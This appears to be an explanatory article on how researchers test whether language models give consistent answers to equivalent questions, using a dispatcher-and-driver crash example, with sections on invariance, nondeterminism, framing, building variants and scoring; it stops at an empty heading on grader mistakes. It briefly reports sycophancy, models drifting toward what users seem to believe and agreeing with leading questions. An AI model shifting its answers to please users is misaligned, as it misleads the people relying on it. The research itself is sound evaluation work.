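# Consistency of AI judgments across equivalent questions and lines of reasoning: how it is tested and what it shows

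## What it means to hold an AI system to one standard

In research on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consistency means that a model gives the same or logically matching answers to questions that should get them. Researchers test for it by asking a model several equivalent versions of a question (variants) and comparing the answers.

Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm sees a brake warning for a lorry, ignores it and sends the lorry out. The driver, who hasn't been told about the warning, is going slightly over the speed limit when the brakes fail, and he crashes into a parked van. A tester could ask a model "Who is responsible for the crash, the dispatcher or the driver?", or swap the order of the two people. Other versions are "Is the dispatcher responsible?" and "Is it false that the dispatcher is responsible?" Either the driver or the dispatcher could tell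 the story in the first person. The tester could also lead the model along different lines of reasoning, or routes, starting for example from what the dispatcher's job required of her or from what would have happened if she had kept the lorry in the yard. The facts of the accident are the same in every version, so if the model blames the dispatcher in some and the driver in others, the difference comes from something else, such as the wording, the storyteller, the line of argument or chance.

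### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It takes the text a user gives it, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, writes these probabilities as κ_θ(· | x), where x is the text so far, θ is the set of numerical settings learned in training, and the dot stands for any possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

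Sampling introduces chance by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. If "dispatcher" has a probability of 70% and "driver" 30%, asking the identical question ten times should produce about three answers that blame the driver. To isolate the effect of wording, testers can switch sampling off and always take the most probable token, a form of deterministic decoding. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used deterministic decoding for this reason. Some variation can remain even then, because tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic may change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known sources of unstable behaviour.

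Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is sound. A reasoning model went through the lines, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. The extra text usually helps, but its tokens are sampled like the rest, so two runs on one prompt can diverge at an early step and end in different answers.

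### Invariance and equivariance

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the two basic requirements in the notation of functions. Let f be the model, x a question and f(x) the answer. Let g be some change to the question. Invariance is the requirement that

f(g(x)) = f(x).

If g swaps the order of "the dispatcher or the driver", the model should name the same person as before. Equivariance is the requirement that

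f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

where g′ is the change in the answer that ought to go with the change in the question. If g turns "Is the dispatcher responsible?" into "Is it false that the dispatcher is responsible?", then g′ turns yes into no. A model that answers yes to both has broken the requirement, although a reader who saw only one of the two answers would find nothing wrong with it. Pres and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, the drift of a model's answers towards what the user seems to believe. Each reply may look reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone lays the replies to different users side by side. Standard training misses such faults because it scores each answer separately.

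These equations treat f as if it returned one fixed answer, whereas a model returns probabilities. Højer accordingly replaces equality with a tolerance. Take a set T of changes that preserve the logic of a text. For every change t in T, the distance V between the model's probabilities before and after the change should stay within a bound ε_T:

V(κ_θ(· | x), κ_θ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T.

The distance is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose a model gives "dispatcher" 80% and "driver" 20% under one wording, and 65% and 35% under another. The distance is 0.15, so ε_T is at least 0.15. A tester who looked only at the most probable answer would see "dispatcher" both times and miss the shift.

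Stability under rewording is not yet respect for logic, and Højer gives the latter a quantity of its own. Let r be a rule of inference such as modus ponens, which leads from "if A then B" together with "A" to "B". Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should satisfy

κ_θ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r.

Here δ_r measures the shortfall. Suppose the prompt states that anyone who ignores a brake warning is responsible for a crash caused by the brakes, and that this dispatcher ignored one and the brakes caused the crash. "She is responsible" follows from these statements, whether or not one agrees with the rule. If the model gives that conclusion a probability of 0.9, δ_r is at least 0.1.

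A model can be perfectly steady across wordings and still be poor at logic. Suppose it gives the valid conclusion a probability of 0.6 in every wording, with exactly the same distribution each time. Its ε_T is then zero, but its δ_r is 0.4. On questions that the rule decides, however, a model with a small δ_r must also be steady, because if the valid conclusion gets at least 1 − δ_r in every wording, no two of the distributions can be further apart than δ_r. A test made only of paraphrases therefore can't show whether a model draws valid conclusions, however well the model does on it.

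Højer argues that training guarantees neither property, because it fits a model to the statistics of its data without enforcing logic. He therefore uses the word "inference" where others say "reasoning". He proposes the two quantities but does not measure them on any model. Pres and colleagues allow that consistent behaviour may emerge from ordinary training at scale if the data are broad enough, but they add that the failures persist even though developers have nearly run out of easily obtained text. Finding out how often a given model fails still requires testing it.

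### Consistency without accuracy

These definitions involve truth only through the premises a prompt supplies, so a model can meet the invariance requirement perfectly and be wrong every time. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected figures that show how consistency and correctness combine in practice. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 Reddit comments and asked it to name each writer's username. They ran the same prompt five times per comment and got five valid answers for 1,240 comments.

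| | Right at least once | Never right |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer in all five runs** | Consistently right: 310 comments (25.0%) | Consistently wrong: 94 comments (7.6%) |
| **Answer changed between runs** | Sometimes right: 146 comments (11.8%) | Wrong in varying ways: 690 comments (55.6%) |

Desai and colleagues report that 404 comments got the same answer in all five runs, 310 got the right answer in all five, and 784 got a wrong answer in all five. The figures in the right-hand column follow by subtraction, because each comment has only one correct answer, an exact username.

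Accuracy over the five runs moved only between 29.9% and 31.1%, even though two thirds of the comments received more than one answer. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the wording of questions, with averages holding steady while results on single questions moved a good deal. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot separate a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. The difference matters to users because they can learn to avoid tasks on which a system always fails, but can do much less about the 146 comments in the lower left of the table, where a single reply may be right or wrong and a second attempt may reverse it.

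Repeating a question and counting correct answers does not fully measure consistency either. In the Reddit data, the model was right in every run for 25.0% of comments and right at least once for 36.8%. Both figures would be the same if the model had repeated one wrong username for each of the 784 comments it never got right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patients' records, therefore also reports the share of cases in which all attempts return the same verdict, correct or not. For the Reddit comments, that share is 32.6%.

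The form of the question also affects which cells of the table can be filled. There are countless wrong usernames, so a model that is guessing gives varied answers, which reveals that it is guessing. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that never gets it right is necessarily consistent, and the lower right cell stays empty.

Nobody has an answer key for the dispatcher case. A tester can tell whether the model's answers agree, but must adopt some rule about who is responsible for what before judging them right or wrong.

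### Three meanings of "standard of responsibility"

The phrase "standard of responsibility" can refer to the rule a model applies when it judges the dispatcher and the driver, the demand that someone be able to account for the model's verdict, or the duty of the people who build or use the model. All three depend, for different reasons, on the model's judgments being somewhat stable across equivalent cases.

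A rule for judging others has to begin with what "responsible" means. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Causal responsibility requires only that A was a cause of O, not necessarily the main one. Role-responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position. Liability concerns legal sanctions, and moral responsibility concerns authorship and blame. In the lorry case, the dispatcher's decision was a cause of the crash, and the driver's speed was too if a slower lorry would have done no damage. Acting on warnings was the dispatcher's job. The firm might be legally liable. A model that names the driver as one cause and the dispatcher as the person who failed in her role has not contradicted itself, so a fair test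 has to use the same sense of "responsible" in every question it compares.

Once the sense is fixed, the principle that like cases be treated alike applies. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of predicting court rulings with models trained on individual judges, starts from this principle and asks whether two judges would rule identically on the same case. Legal idealists, who see the judge as a mouthpiece of the law, expect that they would. Legal realists doubt it, because applying general norms to particular facts takes discretion and judges bring their own personalities to it. That is a fair point about two judges, but it does much less to justify different rulings from one model given the same case in two wordings, because only the phrasing or chance could explain the difference.

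Several schools of ethics share the requirement. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, observe that duty-based ethics assumes impartiality and principles that hold for everyone, theories that judge acts by their results assume a stable ordering of preferences, and virtue ethics assumes integrity of character. All three rule out moral commitments that vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. They also warn that a model able to state a principle may still violate it when someone rephrases the scenario, so tests of blame judgments have to examine verdicts across cases as well as the principles the model states. The maxim is empty until somebody says which differences between cases count, and the driver's account may well leave out things the dispatcher would mention. But hardly anyone would defend a verdict that depends on which of the two people the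 question names first.

Accountability for the model's own answers is a separate requirement. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), a discussion of interpretations produced with generative AI, says that whoever is responsible for a judgment should be able to state the materials behind it, the role of each piece of evidence, the inferences that connect the evidence to the conclusion, and the main alternatives not taken. New material must also be able to change how much credit the judgment receives. Several people or institutions may share the responsibility, and relying on a model is not in itself a failing if the public record shows what the model did and where people exercised judgment.

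Unstable answers make such an account hard to give. Suppose the model blames the dispatcher for ignoring the warning, then blames the driver when the wording changes. The dispatcher ignored the warning in both versions, so that fact cannot explain why the verdicts differ. Anyone defending the first verdict can therefore give, at best, only part of the reason for it. Stable verdicts would be compatible with the stated reason, but would not prove that it produced them.

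Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. No legal system treats it as a person, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The duties then fall on individuals and institutions, although theories of who can be responsible differ on the details. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the business case for consistency partly on legal grounds and cites a British Columbia tribunal that found liability for a chatbot's misstatement. The ruling gives this argument less support than it seems to, because the problem was that the statement was false. A chatbot that repeated the same falsehood to every customer would have been perfectly consistent and would have exposed the company to more liability.

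Stability matters to the duty of builders and deployers mainly because of testing. A company can test only a limited number of wordings before release, and its customers will use others. If the model's answers hold across equivalent wordings, the company can learn something from its results about questions it never tried. If they do not, it can vouch for little beyond the wordings it tested. Porter and colleagues ask that any responsibility attached to a role be practically achievable, and nobody could check every possible phrasing in advance. The duty also need not cover every kind of variation. Faghih and colleagues accept variation in summaries and creative writing, and *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* accepts it in conversational tone, provided that the core information stays the same.

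## Deciding which questions are equivalent

Before testing a model for consistency, the tester has to decide which questions should get the same answer. Survey researchers expect a person to answer equivalent forms of a question alike, a standard they call parallel-forms reliability. *Evaluating Response Reliability Under Varying Likert-Scale Formulations in Survey-Style MCQA* applies this standard to language models with 1,235 opinion questions, each with five wordings of the answer scale and six orders of the options. If two forms differ in meaning, a model that answers them differently may not be inconsistent, because both answers could be correct.

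If a well-informed person could answer two questions differently without contradicting herself, the pair does not belong in a consistency test.

### The changes testers make

The table applies the usual changes to the lorry case. Negation and swapped comparison test equivariance, since the answer should change in a known way. The other changes test invariance, since the answer should stay the same.

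| Change | Example | Answer it should produce | Why it might not be equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Ignored the warning" becomes "disregarded the warning" | Same verdict | Near-synonyms can differ in what they imply: "overlooked" suggests an accident |
| Syntax | "The dispatcher sent the lorry out" becomes "The lorry was sent out by the dispatcher" | Same verdict | A passive sentence can drop the person who acted |
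| Format | A paragraph becomes a numbered list, or words become lettered options | Same verdict | The new format may add or remove an answer, such as "both" |
| Option order | "The dispatcher or the driver" becomes "the driver or the dispatcher" | Same person | Position matters in a graded scale, or if an option reads "none of the above" |
| Premise order | The driver's speed comes before the brake warning | Same verdict | Readers may take the order of telling for the order of events |
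| Language | English becomes Japanese | Same verdict, perhaps with a different word for it | "Responsible" may have several translations, each with a narrower sense |
| Negation | "Is it false that the dispatcher is responsible?" | Yes becomes no, and no becomes yes | "Isn't she responsible?" contains a negative but invites a yes |
| Swapped comparison | "Is the dispatcher more responsible than the driver?" becomes "Is the driver more responsible than the dispatcher?" | Yes becomes no | No can stay no, if the two are equally responsible |
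| Change of narrator | The driver tells the story as "I" | Same verdict | The narrator may know, stress or leave out different facts |

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a question's meaning, so even synonyms need checking. WordNet, a large database that groups English words by shared meaning, puts "gone" with "deceased" and "king" with "magnate". *The Ways of Words* (2023) used pairs like these in a survey of how people react to word choice, and few writers would treat them as interchangeable. Language models react to much smaller differences. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave models questions from the World Values Survey and found that they consistently preferred the answer "somewhat important" to "moderately important". Their answers sometimes changed depending on whether "God" was capitalized or whether "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z. Spelling changes are among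 the most harmless, but in a question about national values, the spelling "organisation" hints at where the writer comes from.

A variant should also change only one thing at a time. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) separates changes in vocabulary from changes in sentence structure because earlier studies often mixed the two, making it unclear which had affected the scores. Changing only one thing is harder when the answer is supposed to reverse. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), the instruction for swapping two options forbids any other change, even to punctuation. The instruction for reversing a question, however, suggests changing "safer" to "RISKIER", in capitals, and calls for a short explanatory sentence. Both additions make the reversal more noticeable, so a model that passes might still miss the same reversal without them.

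In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues gave five models reasoning tasks in three question formats and found significant differences in performance. Some difference would appear even if the models were consistent, because a model that guesses gets half of all true-or-false questions right and almost no open ones.

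### Three questions about the dispatcher

"Is the dispatcher responsible?" and "Does responsibility lie with the dispatcher?" are only arguably equivalent, though most readers would take them as the same question and a tester could reasonably use them as a pair. Someone who thinks the dispatcher and the driver share responsibility would say yes to the first question but might hesitate over the second, because it can suggest that the dispatcher alone is responsible. Adding "at least partly" to both would remove the doubt.

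"Was it the dispatcher's fault?" is a different question, because it is only about blame, one of the four senses of "responsible" that Porter and colleagues separate. Suppose the workshop had told the dispatcher that morning that the warning light was broken and that she should ignore it. Checking the lorry was still her job, and her decision was still a cause of the crash, so she was responsible in two senses. But many people would say it wasn't her fault. A model that answers yes to the first question and no to this one is making a sensible distinction.

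Questions can also carry presuppositions, which are claims they take for granted. "When did the dispatcher realise her mistake?" assumes that she made one, and answering with either a date or "she never did" accepts that assumption. "Was it the dispatcher who was responsible?" assumes, less obviously, that somebody was. A model that attributes the crash to pure bad luck has to reject the premise of such a question to answer consistently. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models tend to accept false presuppositions. A variant that adds a presupposition therefore tests whether the model can resist a suggestion, which is worth measuring but should have its own score.

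### Emphasis and requests for agreement

A question's emphasis can favour an answer without asserting anything. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can follow how a story character's beliefs change. Its original question was whether an event had caused the character to change their belief, which suggests from the start that a change occurred. For comparison, a neutral question was whether the belief had changed, and models were offered either two answers or three, the third for uncertainty. Four models answered 90 items under all four combinations of question and answer options. How often they reported a change depended on both. Even with the neutral question and three answers, a gap of 19.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 29.2) remained between hard and easy items in which the belief should have stayed the same. The error therefore occurred even without the leading question,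 although the wording affected its size.

Agreement-seeking phrases such as "isn't she?" and "right?" push harder. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, examined them in a study for the language-resources conference LREC. They took yes-or-no questions and reworded them in four ways: with a synonym, with an antonym, with an agreement-seeking expression and with a stronger one. For the dispatcher, the four versions might be:

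- "Is the dispatcher accountable?"
- "Is the dispatcher blameless?"
- "The dispatcher is responsible, isn't she?"
- "Surely you agree that the dispatcher is responsible?"

A consistent model that blames her would answer no to the second version and yes to the rest. Takayama and colleagues tested several open-source and commercial models. Many were more likely to answer yes when the question sought agreement, and they were particularly prone to inconsistency when it used an antonym. Some of these tendencies were already present in pretrained models, and the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant did not fully remove them.

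The antonym result may arise because a model loses track of the reversal or because the antonym is not an exact opposite. "Blameless" is stronger than "not responsible", and "irresponsible" describes a person's character, so a careful reader could answer yes to both "Is the dispatcher responsible?" and "Is the dispatcher irresponsible?" *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after rewording, which can reveal shifts too small to change the answer. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the inconsistency.

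Wording a question to seek agreement does not always produce it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) covered 106 models and found that adding the tag "right?" lowered the share of affirmative answers by about 7 percentage points on average. Some models moved the other way, including MythoMax, which became 32 points more likely to say yes. The researchers then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced which letter meant yes. MythoMax's rise shrank to 4 points, so most of it had come from a tendency to produce the word "yes". The average drop grew to 11.2 points on the 102 models still available. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared neutral choices with forms such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree", and found a bias towards "no" whether that word expressed agreement or disagreement. These studies used different models, questions and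 phrases, so they don't flatly contradict Takayama and colleagues, but a tester can't assume that wording that seeks agreement will make every model more likely to agree.

Testers can wrongly assume that two negative phrasings are equivalent. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models whether conclusions about what is probable or possible follow from given statements. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", and others replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". The models answered 52.3% of the first kind correctly and 33.6% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so the model was systematically reading the "not" questions the opposite way from the answer key. People might well do the same, since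 a barrister who asks "Is it not correct that you saw the warning?" expects a yes.

That reading cannot explain everything, because "Is it not probable that…?" sounds just as rhetorical as "Does it not follow that…?", yet the models answered 56.5% of the first kind correctly and only 29.2% of the second. Testers who want a clean reversal would do better with "Is it false that…?", which lowered accuracy the least, to 58.4% from 71.0% for "Is it true that…?" Hasan and colleagues switched off the chain of thought wherever a model allowed it, so these figures describe immediate answers.

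Translation can also make consistent answers look contradictory. As a user of OpenAI's community forum explains in *Japanese yes and no*, a Japanese speaker who likes sushi answers "Don't you like sushi?" with the word for no, because the reply rejects the suggestion that she doesn't. A program that compares only the words "yes" and "no" across languages would record a contradiction. With plain statements, tone can't explain why a model answers "Yes" to both a claim and its denial. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026), which examines models that grade other texts, uses a judge that does this to illustrate inconsistency.

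### The dispute over framing

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people are making a mistake when wording changes their decisions. *Framing Effects*, an overview by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, gives the usual definition, that a framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of a decision problem lead to systematically different decisions. Their *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem. Participants imagine that the United States expects a disease to kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under the first programme, while under the second there is a one-third chance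 that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

When 600 lives are at stake, saving 200 people is the same outcome as losing 400. Yet most people who read the options described as lives saved choose the certain outcome, while most who read them described as deaths choose the gamble. On the standard interpretation, a preference that changes with the description is incoherent.

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) reply that logical equivalence is not enough to support this verdict. Speakers choose their words for reasons, and listeners can learn from the choice. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with minced beef, which people rate more highly when it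 is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Shoppers can infer from the first label that such beef is typically less lean, and from the second that it is typically less fatty, so those who prefer the "lean" packet may be using that information.

Leong (2017) describes two other explanations, both of which treat the preference as a bias. In one, "lean" has pleasanter associations. In the other, the word makes people think of the favourable evidence first, and they then retrieve more of it. Neither the associations nor the order of thoughts has anything to do with the quality of the beef. Telling every shopper the typical fat content could separate the explanations. If the preference vanished, the hint was probably responsible, and if it stayed, the bias explanations would be more plausible. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, asks whether the hint might be part of the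 literal meaning of such sentences instead of something listeners infer. If it is, the two labels never meant quite the same thing. The hint explanation works less obviously for the disease problem, where it is harder to see what a reader learns from "400 will die" but not from "200 will be saved", beyond perhaps the speaker's opinion of the programme.

The dispatcher's record could be described as "She acted on 90% of brake warnings last year" or "She ignored 10% of brake warnings last year." The second sentence may suggest that other dispatchers ignore fewer warnings, so a reader who blames her more after reading it isn't obviously irrational. In a test, though, a program probably chose the wording without any information about other dispatchers, so the suggestion is spurious, but the model can't detect that.

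A tester can call a changed answer an error only if the choice of wording gives no reason to answer differently. Swapping two names in a question easily meets this condition. Saying that a dispatcher "ignored 10%" of warnings, asking "isn't she responsible?" or telling the story in the first person may not. If a wording might hint at a relevant fact, the tester can state that fact in both versions, for example that other dispatchers act on about 90% of warnings, or say that the wording was chosen at random. If the verdict still changes, the hint is unlikely to be the reason.

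A change in verdict that is defensible in conversation may still be unacceptable in use. An insurer that wants one rule for every claim has good reason to object if verdicts depend on claimants' phrasing, even if a human listener would have drawn the same inferences from it. The insurer can object that the model doesn't suit the job without showing that it contradicted itself.

### Producing and checking variants

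Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, give an unusually complete account of how to build a set of variants. They took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones and reordering sentences. They told the model not to change negation, timing, severity, doses or numbers. They kept the wording and order of the answer options the same, so that only the question varied.

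The next step is to discard near-copies, because a variant that differs only by a comma gives a model almost no chance to be inconsistent, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. Alkaeed and colleagues measured the overlap between two versions by dividing the number of three-unit sequences they shared by the number that appeared in either. If the overlap exceeded 0.92, the program tried again, up to three times.

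A variant must also keep the meaning of the original. Many testers rely on a similarity score, which a program computes from numerical representations of the two texts. That score works poorly for this purpose, since "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can come out as very similar. Alkaeed and colleagues used entailment instead, meaning that one text must be true if the other is. Let p be the original and p′ the variant. A specialised model estimates the probability e that one follows from the other and the probability c that they contradict each other. The variant passes if

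e(p → p′) ≥ τ_ent and e(p′ → p) ≥ τ_ent,

with both values of c below a second threshold, τ_con. They set τ_ent at 0.85, and two out of three entailment models had to pass the pair.

Entailment has to be checked in both directions. "The dispatcher ignored a brake warning and sent the lorry out" entails "The dispatcher sent the lorry out", so a one-way check would accept a variant that had lost the warning. The reverse check fails because the shorter sentence doesn't include the warning. Short questions have to be turned into statements before they can be checked. "The crash was the dispatcher's fault" arguably entails "The dispatcher is responsible for the crash", but the workshop's advice about the light showed that the second can be true without the first.

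Of the 2,000 variants, 1,776 passed the entailment check. Two language models then judged whether each remaining pair had exactly the same clinical meaning, and a clinician judged the pairs without seeing the models' verdicts. The models rejected 23 variants, but the clinician restored eight of these on a second look, which left 1,761. The clinician removed no variant that the models had accepted. Only one clinician reviewed the variants and saw none of the 224 that had failed the entailment check, so nobody knows how many of those had really changed in meaning.

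Without such checks, testers can mistake a change in a question's meaning for inconsistency in the model. Suppose a model changes its answer on 5% of the variants that keep the original meaning, but a tenth of the test set has changed in meaning, and the model correctly changes its answer on half of those. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. Very strict checks can make the measured rate too low, because they may reject bold but faithful rewordings and keep mild ones that models handle easily. Testers should therefore publish the number of rejected variants, along with some examples.

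Selecting questions by whether a model changes its answer can distort the result even more. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 questions, finds 60 on which a model changes its answer, and keeps those 60 together with 40 stable ones. The model is inconsistent on 60% of the selected questions but only 6% of the original ones. The selected set is useful for training a model or comparing two versions of it, because each question has a good chance of exposing a failure, but it can't be used to estimate how often a user should expect one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) avoided this problem by paraphrasing every question in six common benchmarks for its 34 models.

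## Running the test and scoring the answers

The tester puts each variant to the model and compares the answers. Some answers will differ by chance even if the wording has no effect, and the person or program grading them will misread some. A raw count of contradictions therefore mixes the effect of wording with chance and grading mistakes.

### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a model says yes to "Is the dispatcher responsible?" with probability p₁, and yes to a reworded version with probability p₂. Repeat disagreement is how often the model contradicts itself when someone asks the identical question again. For the first wording, two answers differ if one is yes and the other no, in either order, which has probability 2p₁(1 − p₁). Averaging this with the same quantity for the second wording gives

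p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂².

If the tester instead asks once in each wording, the answers differ with probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂², so

disagreement between wordings = average repeat disagreement + (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.7. Repeat disagreement is 0.18 for the first wording and 0.42 for the second, an average of 0.30. Disagreement between the wordings is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which exceeds that average by 0.04, or (0.9 − 0.7)². A tester who asked only once in each wording would see a contradiction 34% of the time, and nearly nine tenths of those contradictions would be due to chance.

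Squaring makes the effect of wording look small, since a shift of 20 percentage points raises disagreement by only 4 points, or 0.04. An average excess of 0.04 over many questions could mean that every question shifted by 20 points, or that 4% of them reversed completely and the rest didn't move. Those are very different faults, so it helps to look at the excess for each question.

The tester also has to run each wording at least twice. If she repeated only the first, she would compare 0.34 with 0.18 and get an excess of 0.16, which is four times too high. The model's answers vary more under the second wording, so they disagree with each other more often by chance. The same reasoning holds for questions with more than two possible answers, where the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between each answer's probabilities under the two wordings.

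### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature controls how far sampling can stray from the most probable token, and many testers set it to zero to try to remove chance. When the answer is a single yes or no, the test then detects only a change in which one is more probable. A fall in the probability of yes from 0.9 to 0.7 goes unnoticed, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a contradiction.

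Temperature zero doesn't remove rounding differences either. They arise because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the processor's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order.

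Its explanation is that a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software arranges its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no single user can see or control. So the server can look random to each user even if its outputs are fully determined by everyone's requests taken together.

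The laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a program that compares texts character by character would count a difference even though the answers don't conflict.

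Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adds this method to SGLang, a program for running language models. Testers who run a model themselves can use the method, but those who use a company's online service depend on the company to adopt it.

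According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors also affect outputs. Reasoning models are especially affected, because early rounding differences can change the rest of the chain of thought. A tester therefore needs repeated runs, even at temperature zero, to know how much variation to expect.

### How much answers vary without rewording

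Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, measured how much a model's answers vary when the wording of the question stays the same. They asked 26 open models each multiple-choice question ten times, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. One set of questions covered general knowledge, and the other came from the United States medical licensing exam. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched.

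Most small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings learned in training), answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters reached 96% to 99% on general knowledge at their best temperatures. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the larger models' training data may have included more of the questions, which would make their answers more consistent than on new questions. All these models are much less capable than the strongest current ones.

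The instability barely showed in average accuracy. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of general-knowledge questions that Llama-3-8B-instruct answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%, but its accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. Between runs at the same temperature, its accuracy varied by less than a percentage point. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters answered 98% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3, but for 18% of all questions, the consistent answer was wrong.

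Pinhanez and colleagues chose the nine-out-of-ten rule because a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time will almost always pass. But a model that gives its most common answer only 90% of the time also passes on 74% of attempts, and one at 70% passes on about 15%. Passing on one question is therefore weak evidence that the model would repeat the answer 99 times in 100, although the share of passes over a thousand questions is still useful for comparing models.

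Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, tried to separate the effect of paraphrasing from chance variation. They had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into world, sports, business and science or technology. Each model ran the original instructions and three paraphrases three times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same category in all three runs of the original for 97.7% of the items, so any two of those runs disagreed on at most 2.3%. Its answers under the original and the paraphrases differed on 4.6% to 5.9% of the items. Wording seems to have had a small effect beyond chance.

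The same comparison is misleading for Llama-3-8B because three answers are less likely to match than two. All three of its original runs agreed on 87.8% of the items, while the original and one paraphrase agreed on 93.9%, which makes the model look more consistent when the instructions are reworded than when they are repeated. When only one of three answers differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the 12.2% of items without unanimity correspond to about 8% disagreement between pairs, compared with 6.1% for the paraphrase. Missing or malformed output may explain the rest of the gap, because no model's share of stable categories exceeded the share of items for which it produced readable output in all three runs. With another paraphrase, Llama-3-8B disagreed with its original answers on 17.3% of the items, which is hard to attribute to chance.

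Maiti and Chowdhury ran every version more than once, but their control covers only the original wording. As the formula shows, this can exaggerate the effect of a paraphrase that makes the model less decided. Comparing pairs of runs under each version would have solved both problems without any new data.

### Mistakes by the grader

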